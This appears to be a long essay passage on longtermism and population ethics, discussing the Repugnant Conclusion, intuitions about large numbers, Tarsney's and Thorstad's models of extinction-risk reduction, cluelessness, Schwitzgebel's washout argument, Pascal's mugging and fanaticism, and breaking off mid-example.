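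Pettersson (2013), in *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking*, describes a widely shared intuition that there is a range of well-being within which creating a person is neither good nor bad in itself, while creating someone whose life falls below the range is bad. Pettersson argues that it is hard to interpret this intuition without getting moral reasons in favour of an empty future. Suppose 10^14 people will live, and one in a thousand of them will be miserable. If the happy lives count for nothing and the miserable ones count against the future, only the 10^11 miserable lives affect its value. Someone who adopted the intuition to stop future happiness from outweighing everything else would then have a reason to welcome extinction.

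One could avoid this by saying that happy lives can make up for miserable ones but can't add anything beyond that. One would then need to explain why happiness matters only until it balances the misery.

### Lives that add less and less

Some views fall between these positions. They hold that every good life adds something, but later additions are worth less than earlier ones. One reason for holding such a view is that variety is part of what makes a world valuable. The first million novels add more variety than the next million, and perhaps the same is true of lives.

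How much this reduces the stakes depends on how quickly the value of each extra life falls. If value grows with the square root of the number of lives, 10^14 lives are worth 10^7 units and 10^24 lives are worth 10^12. The larger future is then 100,000 times as valuable as the smaller one, whereas on the total view it is ten billion times as valuable. If each tenfold increase in lives adds the same amount of value, the larger future is worth less than twice as much as the smaller one. Value could also have an upper limit, however many lives are added.

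Bostrom replies to such views that if diversity is only one component of value and another component is additive, the additive one will dominate once the numbers are large enough. If the additive component has a weight of just 1%, 10^24 lives are still worth as much as 10^22 lives on the total view, and this reduction makes little difference to any comparison with the present. But this reply works only if the two components belong on a common scale and the additive one has no limit, which someone who favours an upper limit would deny.

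Defenders of this kind of view choose it deliberately and accept its consequences, though it can look like scope neglect treated as a principle. One consequence is that the value of adding a happy person to the Earth depends on how many people live elsewhere. If a trillion people in distant galaxies had already brought total value close to its limit, another happy life here would add almost no value, although it would feel the same to the person living it.

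### The Repugnant Conclusion

The best-known objection to the total view also comes from Parfit. The total view implies that for any population of at least ten billion people who all have an excellent quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and many philosophers think it refutes the total view.

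Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, argues that we should accept it. He compares three worlds, in which a welfare level of 0 means that a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it:

- World A has one million people at level 100.
- World A+ has the same million at level 101, and another 99 million people at level 1.
- World Z has the same 100 million people as A+, all at level 3.

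Total welfare is 100 million in world A, 200 million in A+ and 300 million in Z. A+ seems better than A, because the original million people are happier and the extra people are glad to be alive. Z seems better than A+, because it has the same people, more total welfare and complete equality. If Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A.

Those who give no weight to extra people can't easily object to the step from A to A+, since A+ is also better for the million people who live in both worlds. They may object to the step from A+ to Z, in which the original million fall from 101 to 3. But once A+ exists, so do the other 99 million, who gain more in total than the million lose. Someone with a person-affecting view would have to say that whether Z is better than A+ depends on which world we start from. A few philosophers, including Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels,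 instead deny that if Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, Z must be better than A. Huemer replies that anyone who preferred A+ to A, Z to A+ and A to Z would pay a little for each exchange and end up where they started, with less money.

Wolf (2004), in *O Repugnance, Where Is Thy Sting?*, holds that every theory of population choice has seriously counterintuitive implications. If so, we have to decide which intuitions to give up.

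### Whether anyone can judge a population that size

Huemer thinks we should give up the intuition that Z is worse than A, and offers several explanations for it. One is that we imagine living in each world and prefer the one in which we would be happier, which ignores how many other people get to live. Another is that we imagine all large numbers in much the same way. He retells a joke about a man at an astronomy lecture who is terrified because he thinks the speaker said the Sun will burn out in five million years, and is relieved to learn that the figure was five billion.

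John Broome wrote in *Weighing Lives* (2004) that numbers such as tens of billions of people "are beyond intuition", even for the best philosophers. He compares our moral intuitions to a builder's eye for timber. A builder can judge by eye whether a log will span a stream, but needs engineering theory to build a steel bridge across a wide river. Broome thinks we should likewise rely on theory to judge very large populations.

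Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, tries to show that intuition can still help. His main example is the claim that some number of very mild hangnail pains, each lasting a minute and felt by a different person, would be worse than two years of excruciating torture for one person. Many people feel sure that no number would be. A sceptic replies that they can't trust this feeling, because the number could be trillions and they can't imagine that many pains.

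Pummer grants that people can't imagine very large numbers, and asks what they would think if they could. He starts with numbers they can imagine. Two years of torture seems worse than 4 years' worth of hangnail pains, or even 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 years' worth. If people would change their minds at some number, he argues, their confidence should begin to fall as they approach it. Many people's confidence doesn't fall at all, which gives them some reason to believe they would give the same answer for any number.

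Pummer also considers a rival extrapolation. Ten thousand hangnail pains may seem worse than one second of torture, and 20,000 worse than two seconds, so perhaps the pattern continues up to two years of torture. He answers that many people lose confidence in this pattern once the torture lasts for minutes or hours, well before the number of hangnail pains becomes unimaginable.

How much this establishes depends on how confidence would fall if there were a turning point. Suppose the turning point came at a billion years of hangnail pains. If confidence fell in proportion to the number of years, going from 4 years to 128 would take us only about a ten-millionth of the way, and nobody would notice a change. If it fell by the same amount with each doubling, we would have covered 5 of the 28 doublings and might notice something. Pummer thinks that someone who knows what a full stadium looks like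 can imagine tens of thousands of people, each with a year of such pains. That would take us to about the thirteenth doubling, and confidence that stayed steady that far would be stronger evidence against a turning point.

We would also expect steady confidence from someone who isn't responding to the number at all. The shoppers who offered about the same amount to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000 did not have a stable view of the value of birds that they could extend to larger numbers. So before using Pummer's method, a person should check that their judgments respond to number in a similar case where they ought to. In *Against Large Number Scepticism*, Mogensen (2022) examines the evidence on scope neglect and on declining sensitivity to lives lost or saved, along with Broome's and Huemer's arguments, and finds the case for distrusting intuitions about large numbers unconvincing.

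Pummer claims only that people who share the intuition about torture have some reason to trust it, which is less than his conclusion might suggest. He leaves open how strong that reason is compared with the arguments on the other side. Huemer's argument for the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't require anyone to imagine billions of people.

We can test that argument without large numbers. If we divide the population of each of Huemer's worlds by 100,000, World A has 10 people at level 100, and Z has 1,000 people at level 3, about as many as attend a large school. The size of the population can't explain why someone would still think Z is worse. If their objection weakens, Broome and Huemer are probably right about its source.

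### Whether more lives are always better

Doubts about our intuitions on huge populations don't apply in quite the same way to the intuition that a huge future would be enormously valuable, as Pummer's discussion shows. A sceptic about such intuitions can still agree that 7 billion hangnail pains are worse than 100,000, because this follows from the principle that more pains are worse, other things being equal. Applying that principle doesn't require imagining 7 billion of anything. Similarly, someone who believes that more good lives are better can conclude that 10^24 are better than 10^14 without picturing either number.

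But scepticism about large numbers does not support that principle. Support has to come from small cases, such as whether one more happy person makes the world better, and the Americans who answered that question were close to evenly balanced. Person-affecting views differ from the total view even about a single life, so neither side can attribute the other's answer to the difficulty of grasping billions.

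The principle also implies only that more lives are *better*, whereas the astronomical stakes argument depends on how much better. The sceptic's warning applies fully to that question. Suppose that on one view value rises in proportion to the number of lives without limit, and on another it rises in the same way up to a trillion lives and then stops. The two views agree about every population anyone could picture, but at 10^24 lives they differ by a factor of a trillion. Awe at the thought of a settled galaxy is no evidence for the first view, for the same reason that repugnance at world Z would be no evidence against it.

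If Broome is right, we have to choose between the two views on theoretical grounds. The reason for the first view is that a life is worth just as much to the person living it whether it is the thousandth or the trillion-and-first. The reason for a limit is that it blocks the Repugnant Conclusion whenever ten billion excellent lives are worth more than any number of barely good ones could be. A limit also weakens arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous value. None of these reasons depends on being able to imagine 10^24 people.

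## Estimating how much an action changes the odds

Someone who regards the loss of 10^24 future lives as enormous still can't tell from that alone which projects deserve money, because the size of the future matters to a choice only if people's actions can affect whether humanity survives. Judging an action therefore requires estimating how much it raises the chance of getting through the present danger, and how much of a future humanity can then expect, given later dangers. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a project that lowers the risk of extinction by 10^-8, and they multiply this reduction by the whole expected future. Both the size of the reduction and the size of the expected future are open to dispute.

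### What a million dollars might buy

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. One is public health work in poor countries, which he values at 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is research on pandemics from new pathogens, meant to raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years.

Nobody has measured how much such research helps, so Tarsney looks for a figure that is almost certainly too low. He supposes that if all of humanity worked on nothing but survival for the next thousand years, it would raise its chance of surviving that period by one percentage point. Five billion workers would put in about 10^16 hours. A million dollars pays ten people for a year, or 20,000 hours, which is two trillionths of the total. If every hour helps equally, the money raises the chance of survival by two trillionths of one percentage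 point, or 2 × 10^-14. Tarsney thinks the real figure is higher, because the first efforts on a neglected problem usually achieve the most.

He also works out what other people's estimates imply for the same sum. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's figures for biological risks give between 6.4 × 10^-14 and 8 × 10^-10, and Benjamin Todd's for extinction risk in general give 10^-7. Todd's estimate is the highest, at five million times Tarsney's lower bound. If 10^24 lives are at stake, Todd's estimate gives 10^17 lives saved and Tarsney's lower bound gives 2 × 10^10, both far more than the 333 lives that Tarsney expects the health programmes to save. But if 10^14 lives are at stake, they give ten million lives and two, so the choice between the research and the health programmes depends on which estimate is right.

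The figure could also be negative. It is the difference between two probabilities, and research on dangerous pathogens might make a disaster more likely.

### Effects that later events can undo

Suppose the research works and humanity survives the next thousand years because of it. A later catastrophe might destroy civilisation anyway. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere and built its own civilisation. After either event, it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first thousand years. Tarsney calls these "exogenous nullifying events" and assumes that they happen at a constant average rate of *r* per year. The chance that none has happened after *t* years is then e^(−*rt*), where e is about 2.718. At a rate of one event per 100,000 years, the effect of the research has a 37% chance of lasting 100,000 years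 and a 0.005% chance of lasting a million.

The expected value of the research is

*p* × ∫ (value per year at time *t*) × e^(−*rt*) d*t*

where *p* is the 2 × 10^-14 from above. The integral adds up the value of every future year, counting each year only to the extent that the research is still likely to be making a difference. Tarsney assumes that the Earth goes on producing six billion years of healthy life annually. In one version of the model, humanity also begins to settle other stars in the year 3022, moving outwards in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star adds another 300 million years of healthy life annually. In the other version, humanity never leaves.

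The table gives the value of the research as a multiple of the value of the health programmes.

| Rate of nullifying events | Humanity settles space | Humanity stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 years | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 years | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1 million years | 47 million | 0.01 |

If humanity settles space, the research is the better choice as long as the rate of nullifying events is below 0.000135 per year, or about 1.3% per century. The result is very sensitive to this rate because a civilisation that lasts ten times as long also reaches about a thousand times as many stars, at least until it has filled the Milky Way. If humanity stays on Earth, the rate has to be below about one in 80 million per year. Even if no nullifying event happened in the 500 million years that Tarsney allows, the research would be worth only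 six times as much as the health programmes.

These break-even rates depend on the other inputs. If a million dollars raised the chance of survival by 10^-10, and a future Earth produced a hundred times as much value as it does now, the research would be the better choice on Earth at any rate below 0.6% per year. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that settlers don't leave a new planet immediately. If they spend a thousand years building up each colony before moving on to a star five light years away, humanity spreads at half a percent of the speed of light, and the break-even rate in the first version falls almost tenfold, to 0.00145% per year.

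Tarsney doesn't think anyone should pick a single row of the table, because a small chance of a very favourable row can outweigh everything else. He suggests that it would be overconfident to put the probability of space settlement below one in a thousand, or to put the probability of a rate of one event per million years or lower below one in a thousand. Someone who holds exactly those credences, and otherwise expects the worst, gives the favourable case a probability of one in a million. In that case the research is worth 47 million times as much as the health programmes, so its expected value is 47 times theirs. If Tarsney also includes a one in a hundred chance of much faster travel and a one in a million chance that each star supports 10^25 digital minds, the research has at least 160 billion times the expected value of the health programmes.

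The case for longtermism holds if we rank actions by expected value. But on some reasonable views about the future, nearly all of the expected value comes from a chain of events whose combined probability is 10^-18 or less, and many people doubt that we should base any decision on such small probabilities.

### Why a constant risk keeps the gain below one century

Tarsney holds the effect of the money fixed and varies what comes afterwards. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, instead asks what happens if later risks are the same as today's. He starts from a model by Toby Ord in which every century has the same risk of extinction *r* and the same value *v* if humanity survives it.

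If each century has value *v* and carries an extinction risk of *r*, the chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*i*, and the expected value of all future centuries is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. The future is therefore worth four centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 centuries if it is 0.1%.

Now suppose that a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and changes nothing later. Its value takes three steps to work out:

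1. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*.
2. If humanity survives, it gains this century, worth *v*, and an expected future after it worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Together these come to *v*/*r*.
3. The project is therefore worth *f* × *r* × *v*/*r*, which is *f* × *v*.

The risk cancels out, because a higher risk gives the project more to prevent but leaves a shorter future to save. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is therefore worth exactly as much as halving it from 2% to 1%. Since *f* can't be more than 1, even a project that removed all of this century's risk would gain no more than one century's worth of value. With 10^10 lives per century, that is 10^10 lives, however long the Earth stays habitable.

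This changes Greaves and MacAskill's calculation a great deal. Using their cautious figure, lowering the risk by 10^-8 saves a million lives, the same number that $4 billion spent on bednets would save. By step 2, surviving this century is worth *v*/*r*. If the risk is 20% per century, that is 5 × 10^10 lives, so the project saves 500 lives, which would cost $2 million with bednets. If the risk is 0.1% per century, the project saves 100,000 lives.

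People who want others to take extinction seriously often stress how likely it is. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for extinction. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad points out that such estimates can weaken their case. If the danger stays that high, humanity will probably die out in one of the next few centuries even if we prevent extinction in this one.

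The ceiling applies only if every century is equally valuable. Suppose instead that the value of a century grows with the cube of time, as it roughly does when humanity spreads through space in all directions. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth 60 centuries like the present one if the risk is 20% per century, and 75 million if it is 0.2%. Growth can therefore make the value of the cut astronomical, but only when the risk is low. Without growth, even permanently removing nine tenths of a 20% risk would gain only 45 centuries, because at the remaining risk of 2% per century humanity would probably still not last more than a few thousand years.

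Assumptions about background risk and how long a reduction in risk lasts can greatly change the estimated cost of saving a year of life. Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%, with 10^16 years of human life at stake. One of their three models gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved, which is better than the roughly $100 that Thorstad uses as a benchmark for the best health charities. They left out the background risk, which is the risk of extinction that remains whatever the project does, including from other kinds of catastrophe. They also assumed that the 1% reduction would last for a million years. If the total risk is 20% per century and the money reduces biological risk in this century only, as Thorstad assumes, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. With a total risk of 1% per century, it is $1,800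 to $5,000.

The same mistake is easy to make with a phrase such as "one-millionth of one percentage point". In a 2013 paper, Bostrom multiplied that figure by the 10^16 people who could live on Earth over the next billion years and got a hundred million lives. This treats surviving the present danger as if it meant surviving for the full billion years. If the risk were constant, it would have to be below about two in a million per century for humanity to have even a 10^-8 chance of lasting that long. Many longtermists think today's risk is roughly a hundred thousand times higher.

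### Whether the danger will pass

We have to suppose that the risk will fall and stay low to get from 10^10 lives to an astronomical number. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that a civilisation is in danger between learning how to destroy itself and learning how not to. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. If it is true, lowering today's risk also raises the chance of reaching the safe period, so we have to count the value of that period too.

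The dangerous period must also be short. Suppose that the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards. A project that cuts this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of reaching safety by 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 1.6 percentage points. The safe future is worth about a thousand centuries, so the project gains 16 centuries. (The text of Thorstad's penultimate draft gives 160, but his formula and table both give 16.) If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the gain falls to 2.8 centuries. If it lasts fifty, the gain is a tenth of a century, because humanity would almost certainly not reach safety even with the project. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who faces the same daily chance all year. The first should do everything possible to survive the weekend, while the second might do better to enjoy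 the time left.

Thorstad examines several reasons to expect safety and finds them too weak. One is Sagan and Ord's hope that humanity will become wiser, for instance by acting as one community instead of competing nations. But India and China each already have more than 15% of the world's population. If their governments cared about everybody instead of only their own citizens, each would have less than seven times as many people to protect. That increase is small compared with a two-hundredfold fall in risk, from 20% to 0.1%.

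The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in more detail that the risk of extinction will eventually fall towards zero if society allocates its resources well. As people get richer, further consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so such a society will shift more and more of its resources into safety. Thorstad thinks this is one of the best arguments available, but he doubts two of its assumptions. Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the cause of the danger, but most people who worry about extinction blame new technology, and safety technology can be dangerous too. A system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also send one towards it. Thorstad also sees little reason to expect countries to allocate their resources well, since each would prefer that the others pay to protect humanity.

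Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanic eruptions, but Ord puts the total natural risk at one in 10,000 per century, a tiny part of the one in six he estimates for all existential risks. A colony on Mars might not be safe from an engineered pathogen or a hostile artificial intelligence that had already killed everyone on Earth. Colonies many light years apart would be better protected, but they probably won't exist for thousands of years, and humanity would have to survive a long dangerous period first.

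A post titled *Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that nobody should be confident that the risk is constant. The British government's Stern Review of climate economics assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year. That seems plausible for one century, but it implies that humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years, which the post rejects as much too low. Some dangers, such as asteroids, recur for as long as we are exposed to them, but others may come only once. The danger from AI that far exceeds human abilities may be over if people survive its development, and it never existed if such AI is impossible. A friendly system might even protect humanity from everything else. Thorstad leaves such AI out of his paper because it raises too many separate questions. The post concludes that it is reasonable to give a 5% or 10% chance to some development that secures humanity's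 survival for the long term.

Such a credence would be enough to raise the expected value above the ceiling. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the risk falls from 20% this century to one in a million in every later century. If it does, a project that cuts this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 20,000 centuries, and 5% of that is 1,000 centuries, or 10^13 lives. If the risk never falls, the same project is worth a tenth of a century, or 10^9 lives. The unlikely case contributes nearly all of the value, so Thorstad would have to show that a lasting fall in risk is extremely improbable, but his arguments mainly show that nobody has given good reasons to expect one.

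Doubt about the risk raises the value of reducing it only if the danger might be high now and low later. Suppose we are unsure whether the risk is 20% or 0.1% per century but confident that it will never change. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth *f* × *v* in both cases, so our uncertainty adds nothing to the value. Tarsney's model allows for a danger that is high now and low later, because he chooses the effect of the money and the later rate of catastrophes separately.

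### Guessing at one in a million

A commenter on the same post asked why the chance of lasting safety should be 5% and not 0.5% or 50%. The author answered that the figure was a subjective judgement, but that 0.5% seemed too low. Many of the probabilities in this debate are subjective judgements too, and psychologists have studied how well people make them on questions where researchers know the right answer.

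In the classic experiments reported in *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people factual questions and had them state the odds that their answers were correct. When people gave odds of a million to one, they were wrong about one time in ten, though accurate odds would have meant about one mistake in a million answers.

Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa instead asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true values of quantities such as the number of eggs produced in the United States. About 2% of the true values should have fallen outside these ranges, but Yudkowsky's chapter on bias reports that 42.6% did. Another group gave ranges that they were 99.9% sure of and was wrong 40% of the time, so asking for much more certainty made almost no difference. After training, in which people saw their results and had the problem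 explained to them, the share of true values outside their ranges fell from 34% to 19%.

Not every event we consider a million to one against has a 10% chance of happening. We can be confident that a particular lottery ticket will lose, because we know how many tickets there are. People in these experiments were reporting how sure they felt, and people who feel very sure can't tell from that feeling whether a chance is one in ten or one in a million. So how much we can trust a tiny probability depends on how it was estimated. Tarsney got 2 × 10^-14 by dividing one quantity by another, not by consulting his feelings, and the answer is as reliable as his assumption that all of humanity's efforts for a thousand years would achieve a change of one percentage point.

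Overconfidence can also lead people to dismiss a possibility too quickly. One of Tarsney's reviewers suggested that the chance of very fast space travel, or of vast populations of digital minds, might be as small as 10^-1000. Tarsney thought this was overconfident, and the experiments support him. To justify a probability that small, the reviewer would have to be almost certain that no mistake in physics or in their own reasoning had produced it.

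Practice improves judgement when people find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do every day. People who make forecasts about the far future get no such feedback. Tarsney cites Philip Tetlock's research on political experts, whose accuracy declined towards chance as they looked further ahead but stayed significantly above it. He knows of no collection of checkable forecasts that look more than a century ahead. An estimate that some project lowers the risk of extinction by 10^-8 can't be checked either, because if humanity survives, the result will look the same whether the true figure was 10^-8, 10^-12 or zero.

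### Not knowing whether an action helps

We may also not know whether an effect is good or bad, which is a deeper worry than disagreement about its size. G. E. Moore wrote in 1903 that we can claim to calculate the effects of our actions only within an "immediate" future. James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) develops the point. Almost anything we do can affect who meets whom and who is born, and those people affect others in turn, so we can foresee only a very small part of the consequences. Thorstad gives the example of a driver who might run over the future founder of a world government, or the founder's main opponent. Even then, we would not know which to hope for, because the government might be a bad one.

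Hilary Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that many of these cases are harmless. If I help somebody across the road, I may change the course of history, but I have no more reason to expect a disaster from helping than from not helping. The possibilities balance, so I can go by the effects I can foresee. She thinks the hard cases are those in which we have reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them. For example, saving children from malaria will change the size of future populations. There are serious arguments both that this will benefit later generations and that it will harm them, and they don't cancel out just because we can't say which are stronger.

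In such a case, a person may be unable to settle on a single number. Suppose that a project will save 1,000 lives now, and that reasonable estimates of its long-run effect range from a billion lives lost to a billion saved. Adding the 1,000 lives barely changes that range. A person who assumed that the long-run effect is zero, because zero is in the middle, would be claiming knowledge they don't have.

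Longtermists hope that work on extinction avoids this problem. We can identify particular dangers, such as a laboratory leak or a nuclear war, and take steps to prevent them. If a future with people in it is better than one without, we don't need to know who will live in it or what they will do. That makes the far-future effects of this work easier to judge than those of a bednet charity, but only if we are right that the future will be good on the whole and that our precautions make disaster less likely.

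Thorstad also doubts that the escape works. His paper identifies three overlooked factors that change published estimates by orders of magnitude: the difference between the risk in one century and the risk over all centuries, the background risk, and the way populations actually grow or shrink. If researchers missed these three, they have probably missed others. Those could make work on extinction look better or worse, so a person who knows only that they exist can't correct for them.

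This is close to a separate objection, which philosophers call unawareness. To calculate an expected value, we have to list the possible outcomes before we can give them probabilities, and for the far future we can't complete the list. Tarsney remarks that most of the dangers people worry about now were unimaginable a hundred years ago. Someone listing the threats to humanity in 1900 could have been perfectly calibrated about every item and still left out nuclear weapons. Anthony DiGiovanni argues in *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance* (2025) that our grasp of the possible outcomes is too incomplete and coarse for us to say whether our actions make the world better overall.

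We could add "everything we haven't thought of" to the list, but we would then have to estimate how likely it is and how good or bad, and the other items don't help us do that. A more promising reply is that survival gives people time to discover what we missed, which is a reason to prefer it even if we can't describe the outcomes. But this reply assumes that our descendants will make good use of what they learn, and it doesn't help us tell whether a particular project makes survival more likely.

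### Whether anything done now matters in a billion years

In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel concludes that expectations about the world a billion years from now should not affect our decisions at all. He accepts that one can tell a plausible story in which preventing extinction leads to a billion good years. But he argues that equally plausible stories support the opposite conclusion, and that we have no good way to choose between them.

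In one of these stories, a nuclear war has a 5% chance of killing everyone, but otherwise frightens the survivors into taking more care, so that the risk of extinction falls from 2% to 1.9% per century for the next 10,000 years. Humanity's chance of lasting that long is 13.3% without the war and 14.0% with it. Schwitzgebel uses the story to show how easy it is to produce a calculation in favour of nuclear war, not to recommend one. In another story, humans are almost certain to destroy themselves within 10,000 years and will badly damage the planet when they do. If they died out peacefully now, dolphins and other animals would fare better over the next billion years, and a gentler intelligent species might evolve.

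Schwitzgebel denies that we have grounds for thinking that preventing extinction is even slightly more likely to help than to harm. If we did, a 50.1% chance of helping against a 49.9% chance of harming would be decisive when trillions of lives depended on it.

This seems too strong for some of his examples. In the story about nuclear war, the advantage depends on the assumption that the survivors would be more careful for 10,000 years. If the effect wore off after 1,000 years, the war would lower humanity's chances, because the added caution would save about 1% of the possible futures over that period, while the war would end 5% at once. We have some evidence about how long people remember disasters, and it doesn't suggest 10,000 years. So a story can be as easy to invent as another and still be less likely. But a longtermist who dismisses the war story for assuming that an effect lasts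 10,000 years has to explain why the effects of their own project would last longer. The best explanation is Greaves and MacAskill's, that extinction is permanent but caution can wear off.

Schwitzgebel also argues from some physical theories that imply the universe will last forever and everything we do will have infinitely many good and bad effects. If we give such a theory even a small probability, the expected value of every action includes an infinite gain and an infinite loss, so it is undefined. But this problem applies equally to giving money to a hospital and preventing extinction, so it is a reason to repair the theory of expected value, or to use it only for finite effects, not a reason to prefer one action over the other. Schwitzgebel recognises that we could leave out whatever happens after the stars have burned out, because we know nothing about it, but he asks why the same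 ignorance should not lead us to stop counting effects much earlier.

His last argument is that, even if we could guess which actions help, their expected effect after a billion years would be negligible. Tarsney's model suggests that longtermists could accept this without weakening their case much. If humanity settles space and nullifying events happen once in 100,000 years, the research is worth 33,000 times as much as the health programmes, and 99% of its value comes within about a million years. Tarsney concludes that there is some reason to be longtermists on a scale of thousands or millions of years instead of billions.

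However, a shorter horizon does not answer the argument about competing stories, because the story about nuclear war needs only 10,000 years. In an earlier essay, quoted in *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022), Schwitzgebel had already rejected appeals to what might happen in a million years. He agrees with much of Ord's practical advice about reducing risk, but would justify it by looking a few centuries ahead. If only the next five centuries count, with 10^10 lives in each, a project that lowers the risk of extinction by 10^-8 saves at most 500 lives in expectation. The limit is the same if all future centuries count but the risk stays at 20% per century.

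## Multiplying a small probability by a vast value

Suppose a project has a 10^-20 chance of securing a future with 10^24 lives, and otherwise achieves nothing. Its expected value is 10^-20 × 10^24, or 10,000 lives. Spending the same money another way would certainly save 1,000 people. By expected value the project is ten times as good, even though it is about as likely to succeed as a fair coin is to land heads 66 times in a row.

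Many people would save the 1,000. They may be failing to grasp the numbers, or they may be showing good judgement.

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, gives reasons to distrust their reaction. Jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. Many people also consider an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. But rounding 1% down to zero is a much larger mistake than rounding 10^-20 down to zero, if that is a mistake at all.

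We can test whether the size of the numbers explains the reaction by keeping the expected values the same but using a larger probability and a smaller payoff. A 10% chance of saving 100,000 people also has an expected value of 10,000 lives. Someone who would still rather save 1,000 people for certain dislikes risk in general. Someone who takes the 10% chance but refuses the 10^-20 chance may understand both numbers and object to how small the second probability is.

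The usual defence of expected value is that maximizing it gives better results in the long run, which is a reason to treat the two gambles differently. A person who faced the 10% choice a hundred times would save about a million people by always gambling, and only 100,000 by always playing safe. But a person who took the 10^-20 gamble once a second would wait about three trillion years, on average, for the first success, so anyone who recommends that gamble needs another argument.

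### Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of eternity in heaven outweighs anything we could gain on Earth. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines Pascal facing a similar argument with finite rewards. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance of repayment at 1 in 1,000. The mugger then promises 2,000 times the contents, but Pascal replies that such a large repayment is much less likely. This is a good answer, because the mugger gains nothing by promising more if the chance of payment falls at least as fast as the promised sum grows.

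The mugger next claims to have magic powers and offers extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that he has these powers and will use them as promised at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger then offers 10^18 days, which gives the deal an expected value of 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet. He should have answered, as he did about money, that a larger promise is harder to believe.

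That answer may not always work. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), which gave the problem its name, Yudkowsky imagines someone who demands five dollars and threatens to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if refused. The arrows are a way of writing enormous numbers, and each added arrow repeats the previous operation. 3↑3 is 3^3, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion 3s.

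Yudkowsky then considers Solomonoff induction, a formal method that gives simpler hypotheses higher starting probabilities. The probability halves with every extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes the hypothesis. Adding an arrow takes only a few bits, so it lowers the probability by a modest factor, but it makes the number of victims incomparably larger. He worries that an AI designed to reason this way would let such threats override everything else. He would not pay the five dollars himself, but he has no satisfactory explanation of why refusing is rational.

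One commenter on his post objected that paying the mugger could just as easily cause the deaths as prevent them, so the possibilities cancel out. But they would have to cancel exactly. If the mugger is even slightly more likely to carry out the threat than to do the opposite, the difference in probability multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 is still enormous. Another commenter pointed out that if we pay, anyone can control us by making up a large enough number. This is a good reason to refuse muggers and to be careful with fundraisers, but it doesn't apply to asteroids, because an asteroid impact isn't a threat someone makes to influence us.

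The economist Robin Hanson suggested penalising claims of unusual influence. If 3↑↑↑↑3 people exist, hardly any of them can decide the fate of all the others, so each of us should initially think it extremely unlikely that we can. Dividing the probability of such a claim by the number of people it concerns makes that number cancel out of the expected value. The encyclopedia article *Pascal's mugging* calls this a "leverage penalty" and reports Yudkowsky's criticism that it could make us dismiss such a claim even when it is probable enough to act on.

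The penalty resembles the doomsday argument, which also treats an unusual position among all people as unlikely in advance. If 10^24 people will follow us, our influence is unusual, and a penalty of that size would set the starting odds against it at about 10^24 to one. Evidence can overcome odds like that. Eighty coin tosses can come out in about 10^24 different ways, yet someone who watches them readily believes the sequence they saw. Evidence about physics and our place in history might similarly persuade us that we live near the beginning of a long future. But no human could collect enough evidence to overcome a penalty of 3↑↑↑↑3.

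### Two islands

Fanaticism is the view that, for any finite good and any probability above zero, a chance of some larger finite good at that probability is better than having the first good for certain. Someone who takes the 10^-20 gamble isn't necessarily a fanatic, because they might refuse one at 10^-30. But ranking options by expected value, with no limit on how valuable an outcome can be, implies fanaticism. According to a summary of Wilkinson's paper, Greaves and MacAskill consider objections to fanaticism among the strongest arguments against their view.

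Wilkinson gives the example of someone who can spend $2,000 either on bednets that will certainly save one life or on research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a minute chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. He accepts that choosing the research seems absurd if the chance is 1 in 10^100, but argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse.

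Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, offers an argument that doesn't assume we should maximise expected value. A volcano threatens two islands, and a rescue boat has time to visit only one. It can certainly reach the small island, where one person lives. It has a one in three chance of reaching the large island, where four people live. Suppose first that nobody knows who is on which island:

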